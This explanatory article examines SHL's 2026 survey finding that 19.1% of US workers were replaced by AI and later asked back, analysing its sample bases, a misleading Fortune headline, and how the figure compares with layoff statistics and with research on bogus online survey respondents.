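# The SHL survey of workers asked back after being replaced by AI (October 2026)

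## What SHL surveyed and published

During 2025 and 2026, some companies that had replaced staff with artificial intelligence found that they still needed people for the work and began hiring again. SHL, which sells employers tests and software for assessing job applicants and staff, commissioned a survey of workers in the United States and the United Kingdom in the summer of 2026 that included questions about this. On 29 October it announced that 19.1% of the US respondents reported that their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return, which SHL calls "AI rebounding". It also published what workers said they would want before going back, such as a raise or a guarantee of job security.

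The survey came as employers were publicly attributing a fast-growing number of job cuts to AI. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026), a Fortune article, cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. In that count, US employers named AI as a reason for 121,401 announced job cuts between January and October 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. The count relies on employers' own explanations, so it includes any cuts that a company blamed on AI but would have made anyway.

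### AI rebounding and the "AI boomerang"

AI rebounding is when an employer replaces a worker with AI and later asks the same worker back. The case counts whether the worker has returned, declined the offer or is still considering it.

The 19.1% result, as Hong reports it, concerns people whose employers asked them to return. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), a blog post with the fullest account of the survey's design, also distinguishes an invitation from a completed rehire. The share of workers who actually went back could be much smaller. Accounts of the research don't always keep the two separate. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026), SHL's report defines rebounding as employees going back to the same job after AI replaced them, and Lucy Beaumont, SHL's global senior vice president of product and design, speaks of companies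 "rehiring" the experts they let go.

Before SHL coined its own term for the trend, journalists used a looser one, "boomerang". Personnel managers have long used "boomerang employee" for anyone who leaves a company and later rejoins it, including people who resigned. In November 2025 Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) applied the word to laid-off workers whose former employers rehired them. The article's data, from the workforce-analytics firm Visier, covered laid-off employees in general, and Visier's researcher found it hard to say what was driving a recent rise in rehiring. By June 2026 the word's meaning had widened further. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) used it for employers reversing AI layoffs of any kind, and grouped companies that had rehired some workers with companies that had only expressed regret.

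A company can therefore be part of an "AI boomerang" without asking anybody back. It can also eliminate a job, restore it a year later and hire someone new. A job that an employer eliminates and then restores is a reinstated role, whoever fills it. Hiring someone new for that role is not AI rebounding in SHL's sense, though the two are easy to confuse in a headline. SHL's own term has also begun to take on a broader meaning. On the day of SHL's announcement, *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026), an article in the trade publication Human Resources Director, used "AI rebound" for a forecast by the research firm Gartner of how many replaced employees companies will rehire by 2029.

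### How the survey worked

According to SmarterArticles, SHL hired the research firm Propeller Insights, which surveyed 2,036 employed adults online in June and July 2026, 1,029 of them in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom. *Unternehmen bereuen Entlassungen wegen KI* ("Companies regret layoffs because of AI"), from the German-language news agency pressetext, gives the same total. Hong gives the same two months, and Tilo gives the same two countries and a total of more than 2,000. The firm's name, the online format and the exact split between the countries come from SmarterArticles.

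All the respondents had jobs at the time, which limited who could report a rebound. The survey's population includes a worker who lost a job to AI, turned down an offer to return and then found work elsewhere, but not one who did the same and was still unemployed in July.

SHL asked respondents whether AI rebounding had happened to them, whether it had happened to someone they knew, and whether they had heard of it. It also asked about the terms on which workers would return, and whether people would rather retrain than leave if AI changed their role.

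The exact wording of these questions matters a great deal, and press accounts paraphrase it differently. Hong writes that respondents said AI had replaced them and that they were then asked to return to their jobs. SmarterArticles writes that they said they had been "laid off or replaced" by AI. Under the second wording, an employee who lost a set of tasks to software, spent three months in another department and then got the old tasks back might reasonably answer yes without ever having been out of work. The accounts also differ on job security. Hong reports that workers asked for written guarantees, while Tilo reports that they asked for specific ones, which need not be in writing.

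SmarterArticles' description of the survey's design doesn't include the question wording or mention quotas or weighting. Quotas are targets for how many people of each age, sex, region or industry a survey should include. Weighting means counting some answers more heavily afterward so that the sample resembles the population. Without either, if a survey happened to attract too many young office workers, its results would overrepresent them.

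SmarterArticles gives a figure of 13% for the UK, and Hong gives 16% for the UK and the United States together. Pooling all 2,036 respondents without weighting gives the 16% figure, in which the two countries count almost equally. The United States has nearly five times as many workers as the UK, so a figure weighted by workforce size would be about 18%. The separate national figures therefore describe the actual workforces better than the combined 16%.

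An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, rather than a random sample of the population. Commercial online surveys usually recruit from such panels, though SmarterArticles does not specify how Propeller Insights found its respondents. People who volunteer for surveys may differ from people who don't. The margin of error is how far chance in drawing a random sample would usually shift a result, at most. For a random sample of 1,029 people, it is about three percentage points in either direction.

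The base of a percentage is the group of respondents of whom it is a share. Bases can change from one line of a report to the next, and an earlier SHL publication shows how much difference this makes. In SHL's *AI at Work in 2025* the company printed the number of people beside each percentage, so a reader can recover the base by dividing one by the other:

| Finding in *AI at Work in 2025* | Percentage | People | Base |
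|---|---|---|---|
| Excited about AI's capabilities at work | 32.5% | 328 | about 1,010 |
| Encouraged by their employer to use AI | 47.3% | 291 | about 615 |
| Encouraged to use it mainly for data analysis | 59.8% | 174 | 291 |

The last percentage is the largest of the three but represents the fewest people. Those 174 respondents are about 17% of the full sample. In the 2026 survey, the 19.1% is a share of all 1,029 US respondents, or about 197 people. The percentages for the conditions for return have a different base, which the press accounts describe as "returnees" (Hong), "AI-replaced employees" (Tilo) or "workers" (Canadian HR Reporter).

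SHL published an earlier survey of workers, on trust in AI, in November 2025. Of about 1,000 US workers, 27% fully trusted their employers to use AI responsibly and 59% believed AI was making bias worse.

### One report and two press releases

SHL published the 2026 results in stages. On 15 October it issued a press release, *The Skills You're Trying to Hire For Might Already Be on Your Payroll*, to accompany the report *Talent Mobility at Work in 2026*. The release described what SHL called a "talent visibility gap", in which employers lose good people and hire outsiders because they do not know what their own staff can do. SHL issued a second release, *Workers replaced by AI would demand higher pay and greater job security to return, SHL research finds*, on 29 October.

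The report is mainly about internal mobility, the movement of staff between jobs inside one company. Tilo (2026), in *Is HR overlooking eager workers waiting for opportunities?*, covered the report on the day of the first release. Of the workers surveyed, 84% wanted their employer to show them internal openings that matched their skills, and 89% said they would willingly take a formal skills assessment. More than 80% were open to retraining for a more senior role or a different one. Their career conversations with managers tended to be about their strengths and what they wanted to learn, and less often about where in the company they might go next. SHL calls the abilities that employers miss as a result the "hidden workforce".

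Tilo's article on the first release covers only these matters and does not mention rebounding. Tilo's later article and Canadian HR Reporter both credit the rebounding results to the same report, *Talent Mobility at Work in 2026*, so both releases appear to draw on a single survey in which AI rebounding was a side topic. The two subjects are related, because a company that can move people into other jobs has an alternative to dismissing them when it automates their work. But SHL did not set out to measure how often employers reverse AI layoffs. A survey built for that purpose would probably have asked when each worker left, what reason the employer gave and whether the worker went back.

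Publishing in two stages has already caused one mix-up. SmarterArticles quotes Beaumont on how eager workers are to demonstrate their abilities, and presents the remark as being about their willingness to retrain or return after AI replaced them. Tilo had quoted the same words on 15 October in the article about internal mobility, where Beaumont was talking about employees who would like to be assessed for their next job in the company.

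### SHL's interest in the findings

SHL, which calls itself "the global leader in talent insight" in its press releases, sells assessments of job candidates and employees. SHL's *Build a Highly-Skilled Workforce with the Future in Mind* says its hiring assessments cover three qualities: readiness (whether a candidate can do a particular job from day one), potential (whether the candidate can develop further) and fit with the team and company. For existing staff, SHL sells a product called SHL Talent Mobility. The product's advertising page, *A Smarter Way to Align Talent to Opportunity*, describes a report that uses data from SHL's own skills test to compare an employee's current skills with those a target role requires, then suggests what to work on.

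The product and the 2026 report share most of a name. SHL's five recommendations to employers are to get a reliable, objective view of their workers' skills, make career paths easier to see, use objective assessment when deciding on internal moves, give managers better data about their teams, and use AI to help with all this. An employer who followed this advice would need something very like what SHL sells. The company makes the same case in its marketing. In the blog post *Understaffed or Just Unseen?*, it urges employers to ask, before they advertise a job or make cuts to prepare for automation, "could the talent you need already be on your payroll?" The title of the October press release is nearly the same sentence.

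None of this suggests that anyone altered the answers. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which questions a company asks, which results it puts in a headline and how it explains them. For example, SHL's headline for its internal mobility report was about visibility, but the obstacle workers named most often was a shortage of jobs to move to (42.2%). Only 24.6% said their skills went unrecognized, and 23% cited a lack of visibility into opportunities. Better testing would help with unrecognized skills and perhaps with visibility, but it would not create openings.

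The explanation of AI rebounding deserves the same caution. In the statement that Hong and Tilo both quote, Beaumont says that rebounding happens when a company automates a role before properly assessing the people doing it, the AI disappoints, and the company rehires the same experts at much greater cost. This may well be right in many cases, but a survey of workers can't easily establish it. Workers know that they lost a job and that the employer called again. They will rarely know what assessment came before the decision, or whether the employer called because the software failed, business picked up or a new manager disagreed with the old one.

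Part of SHL's diagnosis has support from outside the company. Nita Chhinzer, an associate professor of leadership and organizational management at the University of Guelph whom Canadian HR Reporter interviewed, also thinks employers cut jobs without understanding them. In Chhinzer's view, job descriptions are out of date and list only tasks, leaving out things like spotting problems and taking initiative, and managers inflate performance reviews until nobody can tell who the key people are. Chhinzer suggests starting by rereading the job descriptions, which an employer can do without buying a test.

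## What respondents said and how Fortune reported it

Most of the published percentages from SHL's survey combine American and British respondents. The exceptions are each country's rate of rebounding and some figures for Americans alone, which CNBC Make It, the careers and money site of the US broadcaster CNBC, published on 30 October. SmarterArticles repeats two of the American figures, on apologies and refusals.

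The table gives each result with its base. The last column is the percentage multiplied by the base, which assumes SHL weighted all responses equally.

| Result | Share | Base | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by AI and asked back, US | 19.1% | 1,029 US respondents | 197 |
| Replaced by AI and asked back, UK | 13% | 1,007 UK respondents | about 131 |
| Replaced by AI and asked back, both countries | 16% | All 2,036 respondents | about 326 |
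| Replaced by AI and asked back, aged 18 to 24, both countries | 24% | Respondents aged 18 to 24 | not reported |
| Someone close to them replaced and asked back | 36% | Unclear, probably respondents aged 18 to 24 | not reported |
| Had encountered AI rebounding in any form | 52% | All 2,036 respondents | about 1,059 |
| Would want a substantial raise | 51% | Unclear, probably the 326 asked back | about 166 |
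| Would want specific guarantees of job security | 42% | Unclear, probably the 326 asked back | about 137 |
| Would want full transparency about AI's part in the job | 40% | Unclear, probably the 326 asked back | about 130 |
| Would refuse to return under any circumstances | 8% | Unclear, probably the 326 asked back | about 26 |
| Would want an apology or acknowledgment from leadership, US only | 30% | Unclear, probably the 197 Americans asked back | about 59 |
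| Would refuse to return under any circumstances, US only | 6.6% | Unclear, probably the 197 Americans asked back | about 13 |
| Would rather retrain than lose their job if AI changed their role | 47% | Apparently all 2,036 respondents | about 957 |

### Who had experienced AI rebounding

The share of Americans who reported AI rebounding was about six percentage points higher than the share of Britons. If both samples had been random, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that wide.

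The highest rate, 24%, is for workers aged 18 to 24. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), a later post on the same blog, points out that this rate covers both countries. It should therefore be compared with the combined 16%, not the American 19.1%. The youngest workers were thus 50% more likely than the average respondent to report a rebound. But people that young are a small part of any sample of employed adults. If they made up a tenth of this one, the 24% would represent about 49 people. Canadian HR Reporter leads with the 24% and calls the group only "younger workers", which readers could easily take to include people in their thirties.

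It is less clear which group the 36% refers to. Canadian HR Reporter and SmarterArticles both give it in the same sentence as the 24%. Read literally, SmarterArticles' sentence means that 36% of workers aged 18 to 24 said someone close to them had been through a rebound, but a looser reading would make it 36% of all respondents.

The survey's figures slightly favor the literal reading. Across the whole sample, 52% had encountered AI rebounding personally, through someone they knew or by hearing about it. If 16% of the sample had experienced it and 36% were close to someone who had, those two groups would already add up to 52%, leaving no one who had only heard of it unless the groups overlapped. Some overlap is likely, because an employer that automates a team's work may replace and then call back several colleagues at once. It therefore remains unclear which respondents the 36% is a share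 of.

The 52% figure is the weakest evidence of the three, though International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) puts it first. It measures awareness, because respondents needed only to have heard of a case to be counted. Journalists were already writing about an "AI boomerang" in June, when the survey began, so a respondent could have heard of a case from the news, and several may have had the same one in mind.

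### What workers would want before going back

About half of those who answered wanted a substantial raise, and about four in ten wanted each of the other two main conditions. The three percentages add up to 133%, so respondents could choose more than one condition. The coverage doesn't show how the choices overlap, but at most 42% can have wanted both a raise and a guarantee.

None of the accounts gives an amount for "substantial". Tilo presents the findings as support for Gartner's warning that rehiring will cost employers more. The findings do suggest that many workers would ask for more pay, but the survey covered workers' wishes, so it doesn't show what employers actually paid.

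Accounts also differ on what the workers wanted to know about AI. Tilo wrote that they wanted full transparency about AI's use in their role, while Canadian HR Reporter wrote that they wanted clarity on how AI would affect their role. An employer could provide the first by listing the tasks the software handles, but the second would require something closer to a forecast.

It is doubtful whether the guarantees had to be written. Hong and SmarterArticles say they did, but Tilo, Canadian HR Reporter and International Business Times use "specific". Tilo's article came out on the day of SHL's release, 11 days before Hong's. Three outlets are unlikely to have chosen the same adjective independently, so "specific" is probably SHL's own word. SHL may also have used "written", since it published both a release and a report, and Hong links to both. "Specific" is the safer version to repeat. A manager's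 spoken promise of no layoffs for a year would be specific, but much harder for a worker to enforce than a contract clause.

Because the press accounts name the base of the conditions differently, there are three possibilities for who answered:

- **Workers asked back.** Both SmarterArticles posts describe the group this way, which also fits Hong's "returnees". The later post puts their number at roughly 326.
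- **Everyone replaced by AI, whether or not the employer called again.** This fits Tilo's wording and the title of SHL's release, which refers to what workers replaced by AI "would demand".
- **All respondents, answering hypothetically.** Canadian HR Reporter's wording allows this, since it has 8% "overall" refusing.

The 8% is most likely a share of the workers who were asked back. SmarterArticles is the most explicit about this, although its first post describes the 8% as a share of workers whom AI had replaced.

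The American refusal rate also offers a small clue. If 197 Americans answered, each person counted for about half a percentage point, so the only possible results near CNBC's figure of 6.6% were 6.1%, 6.6% and 7.1%. This is weak evidence, because a figure from some other base would match by chance about one time in five, and any weighting of the answers would make the comparison invalid. CNBC's margin of error of five percentage points is another faint hint, because a random sample of 1,029 people would have a margin of about three points, and a random sample of 326 would have one of slightly more than five.

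The meaning of the results depends on who answered the question. The 8% who would refuse are about 26 people if only workers who had been asked back answered, but about 163 if everyone surveyed did, and most of those 163 had never been asked back.

Assuming the smaller base, SmarterArticles' later post estimates that a different sample could plausibly have put refusals at 5% or 11%. The combined and American figures also imply a British rate. If about 26 people refused and 13 of them were American, the other 13 were British, or about 10% of the Britons asked back. The gap between that and the American rate amounts to only about four people, too few to conclude that British workers are less forgiving.

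The 8% who refused to return "under any circumstances" don't include workers who would return only on terms their employer would never offer, such as double their old salary. The low figure therefore doesn't show that most workers would go back in practice. Tilo writes that most were willing to return, though on different terms, and SmarterArticles draws a similar conclusion. The later SmarterArticles post raises the opposite possibility, that someone who rules out returning in a survey may accept six months later because the rent is due.

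Among American respondents, 30% wanted an apology or acknowledgment from leadership. They did not necessarily all want an apology, since an acknowledgment could be as little as a manager admitting that the original decision was a mistake. The 30% is also not directly comparable with the 51%, 42% and 40%, which include British workers.

The retraining result, 47%, looks low, probably because the question offered other answers, such as looking for work elsewhere. If respondents had faced a straight choice between retraining and losing their job, far more would surely have chosen to retrain. More than 80% of workers in SHL's report were open to retraining when asked about moving to a more senior role or a different one. The remaining 53% would therefore not prefer losing their jobs to retraining.

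### Two readings of "one in five"

Hong's article, which Fortune published on 9 November, reported that 19.1% of American respondents told SHL that AI had replaced them and that their employer had then asked them to return. That figure is a share of all the Americans surveyed, not only those AI had replaced. But the headline included the words "Nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI are being asked back", which most readers will take to mean about a fifth of the workers AI has replaced.

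The article's text and headline apply the same percentage to different groups. According to the text, out of every 1,000 American workers, employers replaced 191 with AI and then asked them back, which is nearly a fifth of the workforce. In the headline, the percentage covers only workers replaced by AI, so the number asked back depends on how many were replaced. If AI replaced 50 of the 1,000, employers asked back about 10 of them, or about 1% of the workforce, but not the other 40.

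The table shows what each reading implies as the number of replaced workers changes.

| Workers replaced by AI, out of 1,000 | Number asked back under the headline | Share of replaced workers asked back under the text |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 10 | impossible, because 191 is more than 50 |
| 200 | about 38 | about 96% |
| 400 | about 76 | about 48% |
| 1,000 | 191 | 19.1% |

The two readings agree only if AI replaced every worker in the sample. Otherwise, the result in Hong's text implies that employers asked back more than 19.1% of the replaced workers. The headline therefore makes rebounding sound rarer than the survey suggests, both in the workforce as a whole and among those who lost work to AI. However, the survey left out people without jobs. Including replaced workers who were never asked back and were still unemployed would lower the share asked back.

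The text reports SHL's result correctly, but the headline describes a different percentage, the number of people asked back divided by the number replaced. None of the coverage gives the number replaced, so readers can't calculate that percentage from the published results.

The mistake could mislead people making decisions. A worker who has just lost a job to AI might take 19.1% as the chance of being asked back, and a manager might take it as the share of AI job cuts that companies come to regret, but the survey didn't measure either.

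The headline's error may have come from shortening Hong's first sentence, which begins with "Nearly one in five U.S. workers" and then explains what those workers reported. The shortened version puts "replaced by AI" directly after "workers", where it appears to define the group instead of describing what happened to a fifth of it. It also leaves out some of Hong's caution. Hong writes that workers "say" this happened and that it "could signal a new trend", but the headline presents it as a current fact.

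SHL's 19% figure is a share of US respondents, so an article that reports it as "19% of workers replaced by AI" is mistaken.

Fortune mainly added context. Hong discussed the survey alongside Robert Half's poll of hiring managers, the experiences of Klarna and Ford, the count of job cuts attributed to AI, and a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study cited as evidence that younger workers are especially vulnerable to displacement. Robert Half's main figure is about organizations that had already eliminated jobs because of AI, so a reader who has read the headline may think that SHL's figure has a similar base and compare the two directly.

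### How the story spread

The mistaken version appeared a week before Fortune's headline, in *The AI Layoff Experiment Is Backfiring*, Edison's article of 2 November on the technology site Gadget Review. The page's description for search engines and social media reads "19% of U.S. workers replaced by AI were asked to return". According to the line beneath the headline, roughly one in five US workers reported that they "were let go for AI then rehired". That line uses the right base but describes workers who were asked back as having returned. The page description also states that "most" of the workers demanded higher pay and job guarantees, although no more than 42% can have wanted both.

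On 10 November, the Ukrainian site InternetUA repeated the claim in Fortune's headline. Its article, *Майже кожен п’ятий американець, якого замінив ШІ, отримав пропозицію повернутися* (2026), cites Fortune, and the title means "Almost every fifth American replaced by AI received an offer to return". The first sentence makes the same claim, but a later paragraph gives the correct version, as Hong's text does.

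InternetUA also presented the percentages for the conditions (51%, 42% and 40%) as shares of workers who had agreed to return, rather than of workers who had received an offer. The change probably came from Hong's word "returnees", which can mean people who have gone back. Under its headline, InternetUA wrote that half of these workers wanted both a raise and written guarantees, but again, no more than 42% could have wanted both.

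Most of the other later accounts correctly identified the group the percentage referred to. *AI സ്വാധീനം* (2026), a Malayalam article in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, appeared on the same day as InternetUA's account and gave the result as one in five US employees. SmarterArticles, in posts on 21 and 29 November, and International Business Times, on 24 November, gave it as a share of American respondents. International Business Times also included the British figure of 13%.

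Two articles from the trade and technology press used neither version prominently. Canadian HR Reporter featured the figure for younger workers instead. *'Their relationship with the company could be permanently altered'* (Hale, 2026), published by TechRadar on 16 November, discussed the cost of replacing workers with AI if the technology fails. Its headline contained no percentage.

Reports more often confused being asked back with going back than got the base wrong. Edison and InternetUA made this mistake, as did Canadian HR Reporter, which writes that younger workers "have been rebounded", meaning that they went back. International Business Times correctly begins with workers whose employers asked them to return, but soon refers to "these rehires" and "rehired employees". SHL contributed to the confusion when Beaumont spoke of "rehiring".

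International Business Times also published Beaumont's claim that employers don't see the greater harm from rebounding. Beaumont said that people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs to AI, or have been through a rebound themselves, "start protecting themselves instead of investing in the organization". The demand for job guarantees is consistent with this idea, but the published results don't measure trust or effort before and after a rebound, so the claim is Beaumont's interpretation, not a survey finding.

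## Testing the one-in-five figure

If 19.1% of American workers had been through AI rebounding, more than 30 million people would have lost work to AI and then heard from the same employer again. Counts of job cuts are far lower. Sampling error can't explain the difference, but false answers and loose interpretations of the question could explain most of it.

### How far chance could move the results

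The usual formula for the margin of error, at the 95% confidence level that pollsters normally use, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, and n is the number of people who answered the question. For the American result, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.191 × 0.809 ÷ 1,029) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. If SHL's sample had been random, the true share would probably lie between 16.7% and 21.5%. Pollsters usually quote a three-point margin for a sample of this size, but that figure applies to results near 50%, where the margin is widest.

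The next table applies the formula to the other results. It assumes that only people whose employers had asked them back answered the questions about conditions for return, and that SHL didn't weight the answers.

| Result | Share | People who answered | Margin (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced and asked back, US | 19.1% | 1,029 | 2.4 | 16.7% to 21.5% |
| Replaced and asked back, UK | 13% | 1,007 | 2.1 | 10.9% to 15.1% |
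| Would want a substantial raise, both countries | 51% | 326 | 5.4 | 45.6% to 56.4% |
| Would want job guarantees, both countries | 42% | 326 | 5.4 | 36.6% to 47.4% |
| Would want transparency about AI, both countries | 40% | 326 | 5.3 | 34.7% to 45.3% |
| Any US result near 50% | 50% | 197 | 7.0 | 43% to 57% |
| Would want an apology or acknowledgment, US | 30% | 197 | 6.4 | 23.6% to 36.4% |
| Would refuse to return, US | 6.6% | 197 | 3.5 | 3.1% to 10.1% |

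The results about conditions are much less precise than the headline figure. Job guarantees and transparency are two points apart, so a different sample could easily have reversed their order. Only six or seven more refusals would have raised the American refusal rate to about 10%.

CNBC's American figures came with a 5% margin of error, according to SmarterArticles. A random sample needs about 384 people for a five-point margin on a result near 50%, and no group in the survey is that size. The closest is the 326 people across both countries who reported a rebound, but the 197 Americans among them would have a margin of 7 points.

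Weighting could also produce a margin of 5%, because counting some answers more heavily than others makes a sample less precise. But the weighting would have to be unusually heavy to make a sample of 1,029 people only as precise as one of 384. SHL or its research firm may instead have chosen a cautious round number. The 5% margin is about twice what the formula gives for the 19.1% figure, and it is too small for the American results on conditions.

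Whichever margin is right, sampling error alone doesn't determine whether the headline figure is credible. Even if the survey overstated the American rate by five points, the true rate would still be 14%. The formula also assumes that every worker was equally likely to be sampled and answered truthfully, and it doesn't measure the error when those assumptions fail.

### What 19.1% would mean for the whole workforce

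Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists 6.9 million unemployed people in November 2026, or 4.0% of the labor force. The labor force was therefore about 172.5 million, and about 165.6 million people had jobs. Applying SHL's 19.1% to those with jobs gives 31.6 million people.

The number of AI-attributed job cuts is far smaller. Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up the cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. Its *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) lists 50,437 cuts for that month under cost-cutting, 31,039 under AI, 21,104 under market and economic conditions, 16,739 under closings and 7,588 under restructuring.

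The latest totals come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) for AI cuts and from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, for cuts of all kinds. The last column shows how many times larger 31.6 million is than each total.

| Job cuts announced by US employers | Number | 31.6 million is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to AI, all of 2025 | 54,836 | 576 |
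| Attributed to AI, January to October 2026 | 121,401 | 260 |
| Attributed to AI, January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 222 |
| Attributed to AI, 2023 to November 2026 | 214,218 | 148 |
| For any reason, January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 46 |

SHL's respondents answered in June and July, so they couldn't have been reporting cuts from the autumn. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports 112,713 cuts attributed to AI from January to July 2026. Adding the 71,825 from 2023 to 2025 gives 184,538, or about 0.11% of today's workers. Even if all of those people had been asked back and had a job in July, a random sample of 1,029 workers would contain about one of them, whereas SHL found 197.

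Challenger's count has errors in both directions. It includes cuts for which AI was only one of several reasons, and plans that may never be carried out or may take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The monthly numbers also depend heavily on a few large employers. They rose from 1,265 in October 2026 to 20,992 in November, partly because of Procter & Gamble. October 2025 alone accounted for more than half of that year's AI total.

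However, the count leaves out employers that cut jobs without announcing it, or that announce the cuts as restructuring. It also misses jobs that companies don't refill when someone leaves, and freelance work that clients stop ordering.

### Other measures of job loss

Official statistics on layoffs avoid most of these gaps because they don't depend on announcements. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers each month how many people they laid off or discharged, for any reason. In 2024 and 2025 its estimate was usually about 1.7 million a month, or roughly 20 million a year, including people fired for poor performance and seasonal workers whose jobs had ended. At that rate, all American employers together would take about 19 months to let go of 31.6 million people.

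The British result has the same problem. The UK has about 34 million workers, so 13% would be about 4.4 million people. The Office for National Statistics recorded fewer than 200,000 redundancies in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. Even at 200,000 a quarter, redundancies from all causes would take more than five years to reach 4.4 million.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys displaced workers every two years. The survey covers people who lost a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. According to results published in August 2024, 2.6 million people lost jobs between 2021 and 2023 that they had held for at least three years. Those years mostly came before the recent rise in AI-attributed cuts, and the survey has no category for AI. But it does show how many workers normally lose jobs this way, based on interviews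 with a random sample of households.

Federal Reserve banks have asked firms directly about AI. In *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (September 2025), Abel and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that only 1% of service firms in the New York region said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, although 13% expected to in the next six. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov and colleagues, some of them at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, covered almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the past three years.

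The share of firms can differ from the share of workers, since one large company can lay off thousands. Both surveys came before SHL's, and AI improved a lot in between. Still, for 19.1% of workers to have been replaced and asked back by the summer of 2026, AI layoffs would have had to go from rare to almost universal within months, and employers would have had to reverse many of them in the same period.

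The general labor market showed no sign of mass layoffs. Carrier Management (2025) noted that announced cuts soared but actual layoffs stayed low through at least mid-September 2025, and that economists' estimates from state unemployment claims showed no change after that. S&P Global (2025) described a "low-hire, low-fire" market and quoted an economist who thought firms would rather keep their staff than risk having to rehire later. In October 2026 Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the idea of AI replacing workers en masse did not match the labor data.

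Estimates of which jobs AI could replace are less useful as a check. SHRM (2026), an American association of human resources professionals, estimates that 20% of wage and salary jobs are at least half automated, but that only 5.1% are both that automated and free of nontechnical barriers to displacement, such as customers who prefer a person. SHL's 19.1% is nearly four times the second figure, but that figure is not an upper limit. Rebounding happens when an employer misjudges what it can automate, so many rebounds would probably occur in jobs that have such barriers.

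### Could quiet cuts and quiet reversals explain it?

The best argument for SHL's figure is that both the replacement of workers and their recall are easy to miss. A company has little reason to announce that it is replacing four people in its billing department, and even less to announce that it has called three of them back. In an Associated Press article advising workers whose former employers want them to return, Bussewitz (2026) writes that it is hard to tell how common such reversals are. Asking workers is one of the few ways to find out, and a survey can reach people whose employers never appear in the news.

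Employers may also have cut more jobs than their working AI systems justified. Nita Chhinzer of the University of Guelph told Canadian HR Reporter that companies were cutting jobs before any savings had arrived. According to S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026), firms said only 37% of the AI initiatives they had launched in the past year were live and delivering value. An employer that cut staff because it expected one of the other initiatives to deliver might well need them back.

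Comparing announced cuts with total layoffs gives a rough estimate of how many cuts go unannounced. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers announced about 1.17 million cuts but laid off or discharged about 1.7 million people a month, or 18.7 million in total. That is roughly 16 people for every announced cut. If AI-attributed cuts go unannounced as often as other layoffs do, the 184,538 announced through July 2026 would imply a total of about 3 million.

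This estimate is probably generous. Layoffs in general include many seasonal job losses and individual firings that no company would announce. AI-related cuts also seem to be more common at large employers, whose layoffs attract attention. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's November figures, notes that large companies that adopt AI have relatively high layoff rates.

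Three million people would be about 1.8% of American workers, or 18 people in SHL's sample, and all of them would need to have been asked back. The research firm Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs, according to TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, which would leave nine people. Even nine may be too many, because Forrester expects the jobs to return offshore or at much lower pay, and an employer that restores a job in another country usually doesn't ask the same worker back.

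Even if quiet cuts made rebounding 10 or 20 times as common as the announced cuts suggest, they would account for less than a tenth of the 197 people. If the estimate were three times too low, they would account for about a quarter.

Forecasts of rehiring make the gap look even wider. Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the employees they replaced with AI. Even if employers had already asked back that share, AI would have to have replaced about 64% of workers for 19.1% to have been replaced and asked back. Using Forrester's figure of one half, AI would have to have replaced about 38% of workers, or 63 million people.

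### False answers in online surveys

Online panels pay members small rewards for completing surveys, which attracts some people who click through without reading and some who invent answers. These errors tend to inflate estimates of rare experiences, because only the few people who have had the experience can wrongly say no. Suppose 10 people in a sample of 1,000 have had an experience and 70 others answer at random. About half of the 70 will say yes, so the survey will count about 45 people instead of 10.

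In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy and colleagues, 2020), Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, tested how common bogus answers are by comparing more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. Two were panels that Pew or another organization had recruited from random samples of home addresses, and four were open to volunteers. The researchers flagged people who, for example, gave several irrelevant answers or approved of everything they were asked about. Bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of the volunteer samples and about 1% of the others. Common quality checks missed most of them. For example, 84% passed a question designed to catch inattentive people.

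Mercer and Lau's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), also from Pew, measured the effect on accuracy. They put the same questions to three opt-in samples and three samples from randomly recruited panels, then compared the results with 28 benchmarks from reliable sources such as government surveys. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the panel samples. For adults under 30, the average error in the opt-in samples was about 11 points.

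Errors can be much larger for rare experiences and beliefs. In a 2022 Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a license to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero. Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter described this result in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young adults and Hispanic adults* (2024) and also checked another pollster's finding that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question, and 3% of that age group agreed.

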